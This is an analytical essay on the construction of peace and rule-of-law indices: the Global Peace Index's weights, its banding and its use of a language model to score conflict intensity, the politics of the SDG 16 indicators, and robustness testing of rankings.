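This dependence became more worrying in August 2025, when the State Department released its human rights reports for 2024. They were about a third as long as the year before, and those on El Salvador and Moldova had shrunk by more than three quarters, according to WBHM's *State Department slashes its annual reports on human rights*, which draws on an analysis by the American broadcaster NPR. According to Freedom House, the omitted sections included those on peaceful assembly, election abuses, corruption, prison conditions and fair trials.

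The State Department said it had streamlined its human rights reports to make them more useful and to bring them closer to their legal mandate and the administration's orders, according to Axios' *State Department releases scaled-back human rights reports* (2025). Human Rights Watch's *US Rights Report Mixes Facts, Deception, Political Spin* (2025) accuses the administration of manipulating the record on certain countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *New Country Reports on Human Rights Practices*, a former assistant secretary of state considers earlier editions unbalanced too, but calls the new report on El Salvador, whose president is a close ally of the administration, a whitewash.

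Nobody disputes that the cuts were made, and one of them is directly relevant to the scores. WBHM reports that a country with a pattern of torture now has only one violation described. The levels of the Political Terror Scale depend on how widespread abuse is. Torture is "exceptional" at level 2 and a common part of life at level 4, and a coder cannot tell from a single example which of these applies.

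One would therefore expect the State Department scores to have improved sharply. The averages below come from the number of reports at each level in the Political Terror Scale's *2023 PTS Release* (2023), its *2024 PTS Release* (2024) and its latest release, which covers 2024.

| Source of the report | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US State Department | 2.46 | 2.40 | 2.36 |
| Amnesty International | 2.68 | 2.67 | 2.65 |
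| Human Rights Watch | 3.13 | 3.15 | 3.16 |

The State Department average improved in 2024, but by less than the year before, when the reports were still full length. One likely reason is that many of the missing sections, such as those on corruption and elections, cover subjects the Political Terror Scale never measured.

An average over nearly 200 reports could still hide gentler treatment of a few allies. Israel's score on the State Department report improved from 4 to 3 while its score on Amnesty's worsened from 3 to 4. The average was 3.5 in both years, so the GPI's indicator would not have changed, even though the State Department had gone from the harsher source to the milder one. Averaging two sources protects the index against a failure in one of them but also conceals that failure. A better check would subtract one score from the other for each country and see whether the State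 Department's scores have become milder relative to Amnesty's for American allies.

The Human Rights Measurement Initiative gets its evidence directly from human rights researchers and lawyers, not from published reports. In an article in Columbia Gorge News, the initiative explains that it asks them about their governments' practices and uses a statistical model to make the answers comparable. Its data on civil and political rights cover 62 countries, fewer than a third of the number in the State Department's reports.

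### A language model as a coder

In the 2026 edition of the GPI, the Institute for Economics & Peace used a large language model with access to web search to score "intensity of internal conflict", which EIU analysts used to score. The indicator is one of the most heavily weighted in the index, at 6.3 per cent.

The model works through a scale of nine levels for each country and year. The lowest is "baseline structural grievances". Above it come non-violent mobilisation, heated rhetoric, political deadlock, isolated low-level violence, organised violence in one place, organised violence that spreads, a state of emergency and, at the top, armed conflict. The model starts at the top and works down, judging whether the evidence meets each level. It picks the highest level that the evidence clearly meets and has to explain why the country does not belong one level higher or lower. The nine levels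 then become scores from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. (The published table gives the top level as 4, presumably a misprint for 5.)

The scale changed when the model replaced the analysts. The analysts used five levels, and 4 meant a tense situation across most of the country, with at least one group using force in sporadic incidents. On the new scale, isolated incidents of low-level violence score 3. If a country's score differs between the two methods, the cause could be the model, the new wording or the period covered, which changed from March-to-March to the calendar year.

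The indicator makes up about a fifth of the GPI's domain for ongoing conflict, so a half-point change moves a country's domain score by 0.1. That is the gap between Iceland, joint first in the domain at 1.101, and Chile, eighth at 1.201. No country gets a perfect 1. Iceland's 1.101 is exactly what a country would receive with the best mark on every other indicator and 1.5 on this one, the level for non-violent mobilisation. If Iceland's score was produced this way, the index counts peaceful protest there as a first step towards conflict.

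A language model is worth trying for this job because it can apply the same instructions to all 163 countries, while human analysts who know different countries may use the scale differently. It can also rescore past years whenever the instructions change, and the institute could publish the model's explanations for anyone to check.

The model's main weakness, which event counts share, is that its scores will tend to be too low where little evidence reaches the web. This is because it is allowed to select a level only when the evidence clearly meets it. A country with a censored press would look calmer than it is. The model may also find the State Department's reports or earlier editions of the GPI, in which case the new score partly repeats old ones. And if the model misreads a certain kind of evidence, it will do so for every country, whereas when different analysts cover different countries,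 some of their mistakes cancel out in a comparison of regions.

The model may well be better than the analysts, but readers cannot tell from what the institute has published about its method. In the methodology appendices, the institute does not name the model, state whether it ran the model more than once per country, or report any comparison with human coders or with the EIU's earlier scores. The EIU's review process has limits, but the same appendices describe it step by step.

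A proper comparison would have the model and several human experts score the same countries for the same year on the same scale, without seeing each other's answers. The share of matching scores would not be enough, because most countries are not at war and coders can agree on those without much skill. Suppose 90 per cent of countries have no armed conflict, and two coders each label 90 per cent of countries "no conflict" at random. They will agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

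kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the model and the experts agreed on 91 per cent of countries, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.5, halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. For a nine-level scale, weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. The direction of the disagreements also matters. If the model consistently gave lower scores than the experts to countries with little press freedom, that would be a problem even if the overall kappa were high.

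The institute would also have to repeat the exercise, because companies replace their models often. If a new model scores the 2027 edition, a country's rating could change only because the new model scores the same evidence differently from the old one. To check for this, the institute would need to have both models score the same year from saved copies of the same web pages before it publishes any change in rating as a change in the country.

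## What happens when governments choose and supply the indicators

The Institute for Economics & Peace could use a language model for one of its most heavily weighted indicators without asking any government. Nobody can do that with SDG 16, because governments agreed the goal, their statistical offices chose the indicators, and national authorities supply much of the data. This involvement gives the official figures an authority that no think tank can match, but it also gives governments a say in what the figures leave out.

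### How peace became a development goal

The UN's previous goals, the eight Millennium Development Goals, included none on peace or governance, although the declaration behind them had promised both. In a chapter of Baikady's *Transitioning to Peace, Justice and Strong Institutions* (2025), Keith Krause, a political scientist at the Geneva Graduate Institute, explains how that changed. The World Bank concluded in 2011 that no poor country suffering from conflict or fragility had achieved any of the eight goals, and after that it was harder to treat violence and poverty as separate subjects.

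Some development specialists opposed a peace goal because they expected economic growth to reduce violence by itself. Others worried that donors would move aid to conflict zones where they had strategic interests. Large states in the global South feared that the goal would give outsiders a pretext to intervene in their affairs, or bring the Security Council into development policy. Negotiators eventually merged a proposed goal on governance and the rule of law with one on peaceful societies, and the combined goal was the last of the seventeen they settled. Its final wording refers to peace instead of security and to effective institutions instead of the rule of law, which appears only in one of the targets.

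The compromise left the targets vague. *Turning Words into Action* (Bosetti, Cooper and Ivanovic, 2015), published in the month that states adopted the commitments, called them "ambitious but fuzzy". Target 16.1, for instance, is to "significantly reduce" violence and related deaths. The world's homicide rate fell by 14 per cent between 2015 and 2024, from 5.9 to 5.1 victims per 100,000 people, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*. By that report's standard, the fall is too small, because "significantly" means by at least half. A government satisfied with 14 per cent could interpret the word differently.

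### Turning targets into indicators

In March 2015 the UN Statistical Commission, through which national statistical offices set common standards, created the Inter-Agency and Expert Group on SDG Indicators (IAEG-SDGs) to choose the indicators. Its members are statisticians from 28 countries. The UN agencies that had led this work for the Millennium Development Goals became observers.

The IAEG-SDGs' *Lessons from a Decade of Sustainable Development Goal Monitoring* (2026) describes a rushed process. The group had nine months, received over 12,000 comments, and could not change the targets, which diplomats were settling separately. Only about 30 per cent of the targets across all seventeen goals specify a quantity to reach. Diplomats also attended the group's first meeting, and Koerber (2024), in *Eyes on the data*, quotes a description of it as a "shouting match, chaotic at times". The group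 has not met in New York since, to keep its distance from the diplomats.

The IAEG-SDGs review reports that although the work was supposed to be technical, some members' governments instructed them to oppose indicators that those governments considered politically sensitive. UN agencies also applied pressure, by getting national ministries to lobby for indicators whose methods the group doubted. The review does not name the governments or the indicators, so readers cannot tell which measures were lost to the pressure. But many of the people who wrote the review helped to build the framework, and they had little reason to invent a story that reflects badly on it.

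Before governments chose the official indicators, the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Measuring Goal 16* (2014) examined more than 135 data sources. It favoured two World Bank ratings for the rule of law, and Freedom House's press freedom score and academic ratings of civil liberties for fundamental freedoms. The official list has no such ratings for either. It tracks freedoms by counting attacks on journalists, trade unionists and human rights defenders, and by counting the countries that guarantee public access to information. Governments may have wanted to avoid grades from outsiders. A more innocent explanation is that the framework's designers wanted it to rest on national statistics, and a national statistical office cannot produce a Freedom House score.

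Each indicator has at least one custodian, usually a UN agency, which writes the method, collects national figures and calculates regional and global totals. The custodian for prisons is the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). Its *SDG indicator metadata* (2024) explains that UNODC sends a questionnaire to government-appointed officials in each country and checks their answers against other sources. It fills gaps with data from outside compilers such as the World Prison Brief, but member states review those data before UNODC adds them to the dataset. According to the UN Statistics Division's *Note to the reader* (2026), custodians often adjust national data to make countries comparable, and estimate missing figures. They are supposed to consult national authorities fully when doing so.

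Disagreements during these consultations have sometimes blocked publication. Koerber reports that Denmark's statistical office complained that agencies ask countries to approve figures without showing how they calculated them. China objected that an indicator relied on ratings by experts at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization instead of data from countries. China's objection has wider consequences than Denmark's, which any careful statistician might make. If custodians accepted China's objection as a general rule, each government would be the only source on its own conduct.

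### The rule of law in three numbers

Target 16.3 asks states to promote the rule of law at home and between countries, and to give everyone equal access to justice. Three indicators track it: how many victims of violence report it, how many prisoners are still awaiting a verdict, and how many people with a dispute get access to a way to resolve it.

The crime reporting rate is meant to show whether victims trust the authorities enough to go to them. In Iceland, reporting of sexual assault rose from 3.3 per cent in 2015 to 7 per cent in 2020, according to SDG16 Now's *What is the ‘non-official data’ telling us?*, which still describes the level as woefully low. The rise counts as progress on this indicator, but it also puts more crimes into police records, so anyone who judged safety by recorded crime would conclude that Iceland had become more dangerous.

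The indicator on disputes joined the list in 2020. It covers people who had a dispute in the past two years and counts those who got access to a formal or informal mechanism for resolving it. Informal mechanisms include village elders, whom the World Justice Project leaves out of its scores. But the indicator counts a person who reached a court or an elder the same way whether the hearing was fair or the other side had paid for the result.

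Krause objects that the framework reduces the rule of law to crime reporting and pre-trial detention, and calls it "simplistic and possibly cynical" to think that the reporting figure captures advances in it. His chapter omits the indicator on dispute resolution. Koerber includes it but argues that none of the three indicators measures access to civil justice, which is hard to reconcile with the dispute indicator. The SDG16 Data Initiative's *A ‘Bold New Agenda’ is Falling short* (2023) makes a stronger version of the criticism, because it considers all three indicators and still finds that they measure neither the separation of powers nor due process in independent courts. A government could ignore every court ruling against it without any of the three numbers changing.

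The share of prisoners held without a sentence has a different problem, because it can improve when justice gets worse. UNODC defines it as:

unsentenced share = 100 × (prisoners not yet sentenced ÷ all prisoners)

The purpose is to protect the presumption of innocence, since nobody should sit in prison awaiting trial without good reason. Suppose a country has 10,000 prisoners, 4,000 of whom are awaiting a verdict. The table shows how four policies would affect its score.

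| Policy | Unsentenced | All prisoners | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4,000 | 10,000 | 40% |
| Hurried trials convict 1,000 of those waiting | 3,000 | 10,000 | 30% |
| Courts jail 3,300 more people for petty offences | 4,000 | 13,300 | 30% |
| Judges release 1,000 of those waiting on bail | 3,000 | 9,000 | 33% |
| 2,000 convicts move from prison to community service | 4,000 | 8,000 | 50% |

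Rushing 1,000 people to conviction improves the score more than releasing them, because release also shrinks the total prison population. Jailing thousands of petty offenders improves it as much as the rushed convictions do, although the same 4,000 people are still waiting. Replacing prison terms with community service makes the score worse, even though the UN's own prison rules encourage alternatives to imprisonment. Under the definition, prisoners also count as sentenced from the first court's decision, even while they appeal. A rushed conviction therefore improves the score at once, and the improvement stays in that year's statistics even if a higher court later overturns the verdict.

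Krause points out that a government could release its unsentenced detainees with little effect on the rule of law. But the indicator should encourage the release of people the state had no good reason to hold. The problem is that it rewards hurried trials more than release.

Real figures show how misleading the share of prisoners held without a sentence can be. In Latin America and the Caribbean it fell from 41 per cent in 2015 to 31 per cent in 2024, which the UN Statistics Division report calls significant progress. In Central and Southern Asia it rose from about half to almost 60 per cent. But Latin America imprisons 283 of every 100,000 people, and Central and Southern Asia only 51. Multiplying each rate by the region's share gives about 88 unsentenced prisoners per 100,000 people in Latin America, the region with the better score, and about 30 in Central and Southern Asia.

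Unsentenced prisoners per 100,000 people would be a better indicator, because a government could not lower it by jailing more convicts. A government could still lower it by rushing convictions, and detecting that would require data on how often appeal courts overturn verdicts or how many defendants had a lawyer. UNODC acknowledges that a very low share of unsentenced prisoners does not necessarily mean that criminal justice is accessible and fair. It also recommends breaking the figure down by how long people have been held, which would at least distinguish those held for two weeks from those held for three years.

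### Which figures exist

The great advantage of the unsentenced share of prisoners is that nearly every country has a figure for it. About 110 countries and territories report directly to UNODC, and other compilers supply figures for roughly 80 more. Prison authorities have to count their inmates anyway, whereas other parts of SDG 16 require new surveys.

According to the United Nations (2026), its SDG database has grown from about 330,000 data points in 2016 to over 3 million, and now covers nearly all of the indicators across the goals, up from about half. But a single data point can't show progress or decline. The IAEG-SDGs review, which counts a trend as at least two data points since 2015, found that less than 30 per cent of trend data is available for Goal 16.

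Coverage varies greatly between indicators, and even within a single one. The UN Statistics Division report has bribery figures for 139 countries and territories, some of which may date from as early as 2015. For satisfaction with public services, it has data on healthcare from 148 countries, on government services such as issuing passports from 46, and on primary schools from only 12. Healthcare has the widest coverage because Gallup already asks about it. However, the official indicator concerns people's last experience of a service, while Gallup asks whether they are satisfied with the availability of good healthcare where they live, which people can answer even if they have not seen a doctor for ten years.

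The same report has no findings on some subjects. The first four targets cover violence, the abuse of children, the rule of law, and illicit money and arms. Custodians submitted text on only four of these targets' twelve indicators. The other eight include crime reporting, access to dispute resolution, human trafficking and illicit financial flows. Some countries may still have data on these subjects, but readers won't find it in the main statistical report.

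Better methods could close some of these gaps. The Praia City Group, which the UN Statistical Commission set up in 2015, develops common standards for statistics on governance, which many national offices had never measured. Other gaps may have more to do with what governments want to discuss. UNDP, the UN's development agency, examined the voluntary reviews that countries presented in 2025 and found that SDG 16 had moved "from the margins to the mainstream". But countries did not consistently include some targets, including those on organised crime, corruption and global governance. These subjects are embarrassing, but organised crime and corruption are also hard to measure, and it is impossible to tell from the omissions alone which reason mattered more.

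Outside organisations try to fill the gaps. The SDG16 Data Initiative, a consortium of 18 partners, publishes unofficial data alongside the official indicators. The World Justice Project and International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that promotes democracy, contributed to its 2023 report. The consortium concluded that year that the situation was bleaker than the UN's own assessment suggested. According to SDG16 Now, the consortium's 2022 report found that killings of journalists had declined while detentions had risen substantially. A reader who saw only the figures for killings might have thought that the press was getting safer.

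Unofficial data have the weaknesses of the surveys and expert judgements behind them. Several of the partners also campaign for the goals they measure, so they have reasons to emphasise bad news. The IAEG-SDGs review warns of confusion from "parallel or 'shadow' frameworks" and calls for outside analyses to align better with official statistics. Closer alignment would help when two bodies publish different homicide rates for the same country, but it would be a loss if it discouraged outsiders from measuring what the official list omits.

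### The case for and against official ownership

Krause's most serious criticism is that SDG 16 leaves out violence by the state. He says that police and other extrajudicial killings have at times made up between 13 and 43 per cent of violent deaths in places such as Venezuela and the Dominican Republic. The official list covers torture and enforced disappearance when the victims are journalists, trade unionists or human rights defenders, but it has no separate indicator for police killings of ordinary people. The Global Peace Index, by contrast, scores state terror. Krause finds the omission unsurprising because states negotiated the goals, but he offers no evidence that any particular state demanded it.

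Koerber sees a wider failure across all seventeen goals. For example, one target calls for sustainable tourism that creates jobs and promotes local culture. Its indicator on sustainable tourism jobs was dropped for lack of data. The remaining measures cover only tourism's contribution to national income and how fast it grows, so a cruise port that ruins a reef can count as progress. Koerber also argues that governments are starting to avoid the global indicators by substituting national ones, which makes countries impossible to compare, and that these defects help explain why the goals are likely to fail.

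The examples of mismatched indicators are convincing, but the evidence for that last conclusion is weak. Koerber analysed statements submitted to three sessions of the Statistical Commission and to a 2020 review of the framework. These statements are good evidence of what people complain about, but they cannot show that better indicators would have brought the goals closer, since war, debt and the pandemic also held countries back. Koerber concedes that governments have substituted their own indicators only sporadically.

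The best argument for official ownership is that it has led governments to measure things they previously ignored. When states adopted the framework in 2017, 83 of its indicators had no agreed international method. By 2020 every indicator had one, and the IAEG-SDGs' *Tier Classification for Global SDG Indicators* (2026) now puts 165 of 234 in the top category, meaning that at least half the countries in every relevant region regularly produce data for them. The work also produced new international standards for counting conflict deaths, an indicator civil society groups had pushed for.

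The UN human rights office compiles the conflict figures, which are an example of a cautious official count. It documented 37,163 civilian deaths in 2025, down 23 per cent from 48,011 the year before. It also reports 13,165 victims whom it could not classify as civilians or fighters, a number larger than the decline in civilian deaths. The UN Statistics Division report gives the decline in its headline and the unclassified victims in a footnote.

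Nigeria is a good example of what official ownership can achieve. Its National Bureau of Statistics and UNODC carried out three national surveys on corruption between 2016 and 2023, each covering more than 30,000 households, a far larger sample than the World Justice Project's. They were large enough to identify which kinds of officials most often took bribes, and a minister would find it awkward to dismiss the findings as foreign propaganda. But household surveys cannot detect what UNODC calls "grand corruption" among political and business elites, such as a minister taking a percentage of a road contract.

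Official ownership has also built less statistical capacity than its supporters hoped. One early assessment estimated that producing the indicators that already had methods would cost $2.8 billion to $3 billion a year in 144 low- and middle-income countries. Governments and agencies expected extra money for measurement, but most of it never came. The IAEG-SDGs review, written by people who helped build the framework, still calls it "on balance, a major achievement". That verdict is generous overall. It seems fair for household surveys like Nigeria's but not for the rule of law, where the one indicator with nearly complete coverage can improve when a country jails more people.

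### Official indicators for AI

None of the 24 official indicators for SDG 16 mentions AI. The UN Statistics Division report notes that AI is changing how governments deliver public services and raising new ethical problems, but its figures on satisfaction with those services do not show whether they used AI. A new indicator is unlikely before 2030 because the 2025 review kept the framework's size fixed and allowed changes only in exceptional cases.

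A separate UN body could take up the question. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess existing research on the technology's opportunities, risks and impacts. Its mandate does not include requiring governments to collect a common set of figures. If member states did negotiate such a set, the process would probably be slow, judging by SDG 16. They needed five years after agreeing the goals to have a method for every indicator, and the AI systems in public offices would have changed several times in that period.

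Governments that choose their own AI indicators would probably pick ones that are safe to report. A government would readily count the courts that use AI or the officials who have completed a training course, but would be less eager to count people who lost a benefit because of a faulty automated decision, particularly if the software was its own. AI companies would face the same temptation if they agreed on the indicators among themselves, and they also control much of the data on how people use their products.

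Leaving governments out would avoid this bias, but it would also lose court records, benefit files and the authority that made Nigeria's surveys hard to dismiss. It would be better to divide the work. The IAEG-SDGs review recommends specifying what "country-led" means separately for choosing indicators, producing data, checking them and publishing them. For AI, governments could supply administrative records and pay for large household surveys, while an independent body chose the indicators and published the results without needing each government's approval. Where a government refused to supply a figure, that body could leave the country's entry blank and print the best outside estimate beside it.

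## How scores are combined into a ranking

SDG 16 has no official overall score, so nobody has had to decide how large a fall in bribery would make up for a rise in murder. Anyone who builds a composite index must make that kind of decision for every pair of indicators they combine. The trade-off depends partly on the weights, which readers can usually look up, and partly on how the builders turn raw numbers into scores, which gets much less attention.

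### Scales and averages

The toy index of public safety scored three countries against each other, so dropping one of them changed the scores of the other two. An index maker can avoid this by fixing the ends of each scale in advance. For military spending, the Institute for Economics & Peace fixes them at 0 and 8.37 per cent of national income. Its scores run from 1 to 5, so min-max normalisation becomes:

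score = 1 + 4 × (value − lower end) ÷ (upper end − lower end)

A country that spends 2 per cent of its income on its armed forces scores 1.96, and one that spends 8.37 per cent or more scores 5. The rule-of-law index also uses min-max normalisation, with 2015 as its base year. The World Justice Project's *Methodology Snapshot* (2025) explains that this makes editions easier to compare.

Where the ends of the scale are set matters as much as the weights. If the institute moved the upper end for military spending down to 4 per cent, the country that spends 2 per cent would score 3 instead of 1.96. The gaps between ordinary countries' scores on military spending would about double, even though its official weight would be the same.

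With every indicator on one scale, the maker can average them. Both indices use the weighted arithmetic mean, where each s is a score, each w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1:

index = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + wₙ × sₙ

The main alternative is the weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and uses the weights as exponents:

index = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₙ^wₙ

The two treat compensation differently. Here are two invented countries on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), with equal weights.

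| Country | Absence of corruption | Fundamental rights | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the arithmetic mean, D's low corruption fully offsets its treatment of dissidents. The geometric mean still lets a high score partly offset a low one, but by less. If D eliminated corruption, its geometric mean would rise only to 0.32, whereas raising its rights score from 0.1 to 0.2 would raise the mean to 0.42.

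The OECD handbook tells index makers to discuss whether a good score on one indicator should offset a bad score on another, but leaves the decision to them. The UN's Human Development Index, which combines health, education and living standards, changed from an arithmetic to a geometric mean in 2010. The institute would have to reverse the GPI's scale before making the same change, because a lower GPI score means a more peaceful country. On the current scale, a country with scores of 1 and 5 would have a geometric mean of 2.24 and look more peaceful than a country with two 3s, whose mean is 3, because its scores are uneven.

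### The weights in the Global Peace Index

The expert panel that set the weights in 2007 gave each indicator between 1 and 5 points for importance, and it reviews the weights before every edition. The institute divides the indicators into internal and external peace, and scales the first group to 60 per cent of the index and the second to 40. In 2026 the internal indicators have 47.56 points between them and the external ones 28.28, so:

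weight of an internal indicator = 60% × its points ÷ 47.56

weight of an external indicator = 40% × its points ÷ 28.28

| Points | Internal peace | Weight of each | External peace | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Deaths from internal conflict; intensity of internal conflict | 6.3% | Relations with neighbouring countries; deaths from external conflict | 7.1% |
| 4 | Homicide; violent crime; political instability; political terror | 5.0% | Refugees and internally displaced people | 5.7% |
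| 3 | Perceived crime; police; prisoners; access to small arms; violent demonstrations | 3.8% | Nuclear and heavy weapons; weapons exports | 4.2% |
| 2.56 or 2.28 | Internal conflicts fought | 3.2% | External conflicts fought | 3.2% |
| 2 | Weapons imports; impact of terrorism | 2.5% | Military spending; armed forces personnel; UN peacekeeping payments | 2.8% |

A point is worth about 12 per cent more in the external group than in the internal one. The panel gave 5 points both to relations with neighbours and to deaths from internal conflict, but the first carries 7.1 per cent of the index and the second 6.3. If the institute added up today's points, internal peace would have 63 per cent of the index, so the 60/40 split moves a little weight towards external peace. The institute, however, presents the split as a decision to favour internal peace, which the panel reached after "robust debate".

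Which group an indicator belongs to also affects its weight. The institute counts refugees and displaced people as external peace, although the indicator covers people driven from their homes in the country, including those who never crossed a border. Someone could reasonably call that internal. If the institute moved the indicator to internal peace and kept the 60/40 split, its weight would fall from 5.7 to 4.7 per cent, and the weight of relations with neighbours would rise from 7.1 to 8.2 per cent. The other 21 weights would also change.

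Analysts at the Economist Intelligence Unit score each country's relations with its neighbours. A score of 1 means no neighbour has attacked the country since 1950. A score of 2 means relations are generally good, but politicians make aggressive speeches or put up trade barriers. Many countries seem to fit both descriptions. One step on this scale changes the overall score by 0.071, which is a large difference in the middle of the table, where scores are close together. If the analysts had marked Chile one step worse in 2026, it would have fallen from 52nd place to 65th.

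UN peacekeeping payments (2.8 per cent) count for more than the impact of terrorism (2.5 per cent), again because the two have equal points in different groups. The peacekeeping indicator measures how much of its bill a country has left unpaid, averaged over three years. In the latest edition, 101 countries improved on it. The institute attributes this to the UN running fewer operations and sending smaller bills that were easier to pay. A cut in peacekeeping therefore made the world look slightly more peaceful on the index.

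The institute deserves credit for publishing all of this, because anyone can work out the weights with simple arithmetic and object to them. That is harder when an index's maker publishes only the final ranking.

### How the index scores conflict deaths

The scale for deaths from internal conflict has five bands.

| Score | Deaths in the year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0–23 |
| 2 | 24–998 |
| 3 | 999–4,998 |
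| 4 | 4,999–9,998 |
| 5 | 9,999 or more |

(The institute says that it scores quantitative indicators continuously, to three decimal places, but it does not explain how a score moves within one of these bands.)

The bands are based on total deaths, without adjusting for population. If fighting kills 6,000 people in a year, a country of 3 million loses one person in 500 and a country of 300 million loses one in 50,000, but both fall in the fourth band. There is a case for using totals, because a war with 6,000 dead can send weapons and refugees across a border whatever the country's population. But the index does divide murders by population, and the same adjustment is needed to measure a resident's risk of being killed by a militia. The OECD handbook recommends scaling by population or another measure of size when an index compares large and small countries.

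The score stays at 5 above about 10,000 deaths, as in Sudan, however many more people die. The world's total of internal conflict deaths fell by more than 40 per cent between 2023 and 2025, while the number of countries with at least 1,000 deaths reached a record 20. An average of capped scores reflects the spread of wars to more countries much better than it reflects changes in the size of the largest wars.

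Some limit is necessary, because on a linear scale from 0 to 150,000, a country with 1,000 conflict deaths would score 1.03 and look almost the same as Iceland. A logarithmic scale would solve both problems, because each step multiplies the number of deaths instead of adding to it. The institute already uses one for terrorism, where each threshold is about 13.5 times the one before, and could use one for war too.

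The cap also limits how much a war can lower a country's ranking. Going from no conflict deaths to 20,000 adds 0.25 to the overall score through this indicator, while the same country could subtract 0.28 by paying off a completely unpaid peacekeeping bill and giving up very large arms exports. Few people would consider these changes roughly equal, as the scoring does. In practice, a civil war of that size would also worsen several other indicators, such as the intensity of conflict and the number of refugees, so no country could really offset it this way.

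### Why equal weights are also a choice

The World Justice Project uses simple averages rather than a points system. It averages the sub-factors within each factor, then averages the eight factors. Because the factors contain different numbers of sub-factors, the sub-factors carry different weights. In the 2014 edition, order and security had three sub-factors and fundamental rights had eight. Each factor counts for 12.5 per cent of the index, so each sub-factor of order and security counted for 4.2 per cent and each sub-factor of fundamental rights for 1.6 per cent. Whether a country had civil conflict under control therefore counted nearly three times as much as whether its people were free to worship.

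The organisation could just as fairly have given all 44 sub-factors equal weight. Suppose one country scores 0.9 on everything in order and security, 0.4 on everything in fundamental rights and 0.6 on the rest, while a second country has the first two scores reversed. If the factors are weighted equally, both countries score 0.61. If the sub-factors are weighted equally, the first country drops to 0.58 and the second rises to 0.64. Both schemes use equal weights, but choosing between them means deciding how much fundamental rights should count relative to order and security.

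Equal weighting is easy to explain, and it prevents an index's maker from adjusting individual weights until a favoured country comes out well. But the maker can still decide where one factor ends and the next begins. If the World Justice Project split corruption into two factors, corruption would count for two ninths of the index instead of one eighth. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli call composite indicators "fraught with normative assumptions" in both the selection of variables and their weighting, and equal weights also depend on somebody's values.

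### Testing the ranking against other weights

No set of weights is the correct one, so it is useful to know how much a ranking depends on them. The Institute for Economics & Peace says that around 70 per cent of all comparisons between two countries in the GPI come out the same whatever weights are given to its three domains (ongoing conflict, safety and security, and militarisation). To test this, it recalculated the index more than 5,100 times, using every combination of weights that adds up to 1 in steps of 0.01.

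We can tell whether two countries keep their order under every weighting without trying each one. They do so only if one country scores at least as well as the other in all three domains. Some of these combinations give one domain all the weight, so a country that does worse in even one domain will rank lower under at least one weighting. A country that does at least as well in all three can never rank lower, because its weighted average can't be worse. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012) proved this rule for any weighted average in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*.

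With 163 countries there are 163 × 162 ÷ 2 = 13,203 pairs. If 70 per cent of them keep the same order whatever the weights, the order of the other 3,960 or so depends on the weights chosen. One such pair is Mauritius, which came 18th in 2026, and Norway, which came 33rd.

| Country | Ongoing conflict | Safety and security | Militarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1.565 | 1.243 | 2.689 |
| Mauritius | 1.101 | 2.096 | 1.369 |

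Norway has the best safety score in the world, but it is far more militarised than Mauritius and does worse on conflict. Let s be the weight of safety, with the remaining weight split equally between the other two domains. Norway's total is then 1.243 × s + 2.127 × (1 − s), where 2.127 is the average of its other two scores. The total for Mauritius is 2.096 × s + 1.235 × (1 − s). The totals are equal when s is about 0.51. Above that, Norway's total is lower, so it ranks as more peaceful.

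The safety indicators carry 47 per cent of the index as the methodology lists them, or 44 per cent if access to small arms counts as militarisation instead. Somebody deciding where to live could reasonably give safety more than half the weight, and would then be right to put Norway first. A critic of the arms trade would have equally good reasons to prefer Mauritius.

The 70 per cent figure is doubtful because it does not seem to follow from the domain scores that the institute prints in the same report. Selecting every tenth country in the 2026 ranking, starting from 1st, 5th and 6th place, gives three groups with 376 pairs within them. Only 191 of these pairs, or 51 per cent, pass the test. The groups contain no close neighbours, which are the pairs most likely to fail, so the share for the whole table is probably no higher. If about half of all pairs pass, the order of some 6,500 pairs,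 rather than 3,960, depends on the weights. The institute may have used an earlier edition or domain scores that it built differently. It does not say which year's data it used, but it could resolve the discrepancy by publishing its calculation.

Readers learn little about the comparisons they care about from the overall percentage, even when it is correct. Iceland ranks above Sudan under any weights, and a table of 163 countries contains thousands of pairs like that. Among the top ten countries, only eight of the 45 pairs keep the same order under every weighting, and all eight involve Iceland. Iceland does not stay ahead of Finland under every weighting, because Finland's safety score is better by 0.001.

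The Human Development Index shows the same pattern, which is relevant because the institute defends the GPI as equally robust. Using data for 2004, Foster and colleagues found that 69.7 per cent of pairs among 177 countries kept their order under every weighting, but only four of the 45 pairs in the top ten did.

Iceland's failure against Finland also shows that the test is in one way too strict. Nobody would defend a peace index that gave safety all the weight, so a reversal that happens only near that extreme should not trouble anyone. Foster and colleagues offer a more useful measure:

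robustness = A ÷ (A + B)

Here A is the gap between two countries under the published weights, and B is the largest gap in the opposite direction under any weights. If the order never reverses, B is zero and robustness is 100 per cent. Otherwise, the result is the largest share of the total weight that a critic could redistribute freely without changing the order. In the Human Development Index, Australia led Sweden by 0.006 and Ireland led Canada by the same amount, but the first lead was 100 per cent robust and the second only 14 per cent. The size of a gap is therefore a poor guide to its robustness. For Mauritius and Norway, A is 0.102 and B is the difference in their safety scores, 0.853, which gives a robustness of about 11 per cent. Shifting more than about a ninth of the total weight to safety would put Norway ahead.

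In other respects the institute's test is too lenient. It varies the three domain weights but keeps the weights of the 23 indicators within them fixed. One country can score better than another in a domain overall while having far more prisoners or worse political terror. If the institute tested the indicators directly, a pair of countries would pass only if one did at least as well as the other on all 23, and very few pairs would. The test also keeps the scoring bands fixed, so it doesn't show how the ranking would change if the index counted war deaths per head. For small countries at war, that might matter more than any change of weights.

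### What the European Commission's auditors found

The World Justice Project has gone further and repeatedly invited the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), which co-wrote the OECD handbook, to audit the statistics behind its index. The 2012 edition scored each dimension of the rule of law separately and had no overall score. Saisana and Saltelli (2012), in *Statistical Audit*, concluded that an overall index would be statistically justified, and by 2014 the organisation was publishing one.

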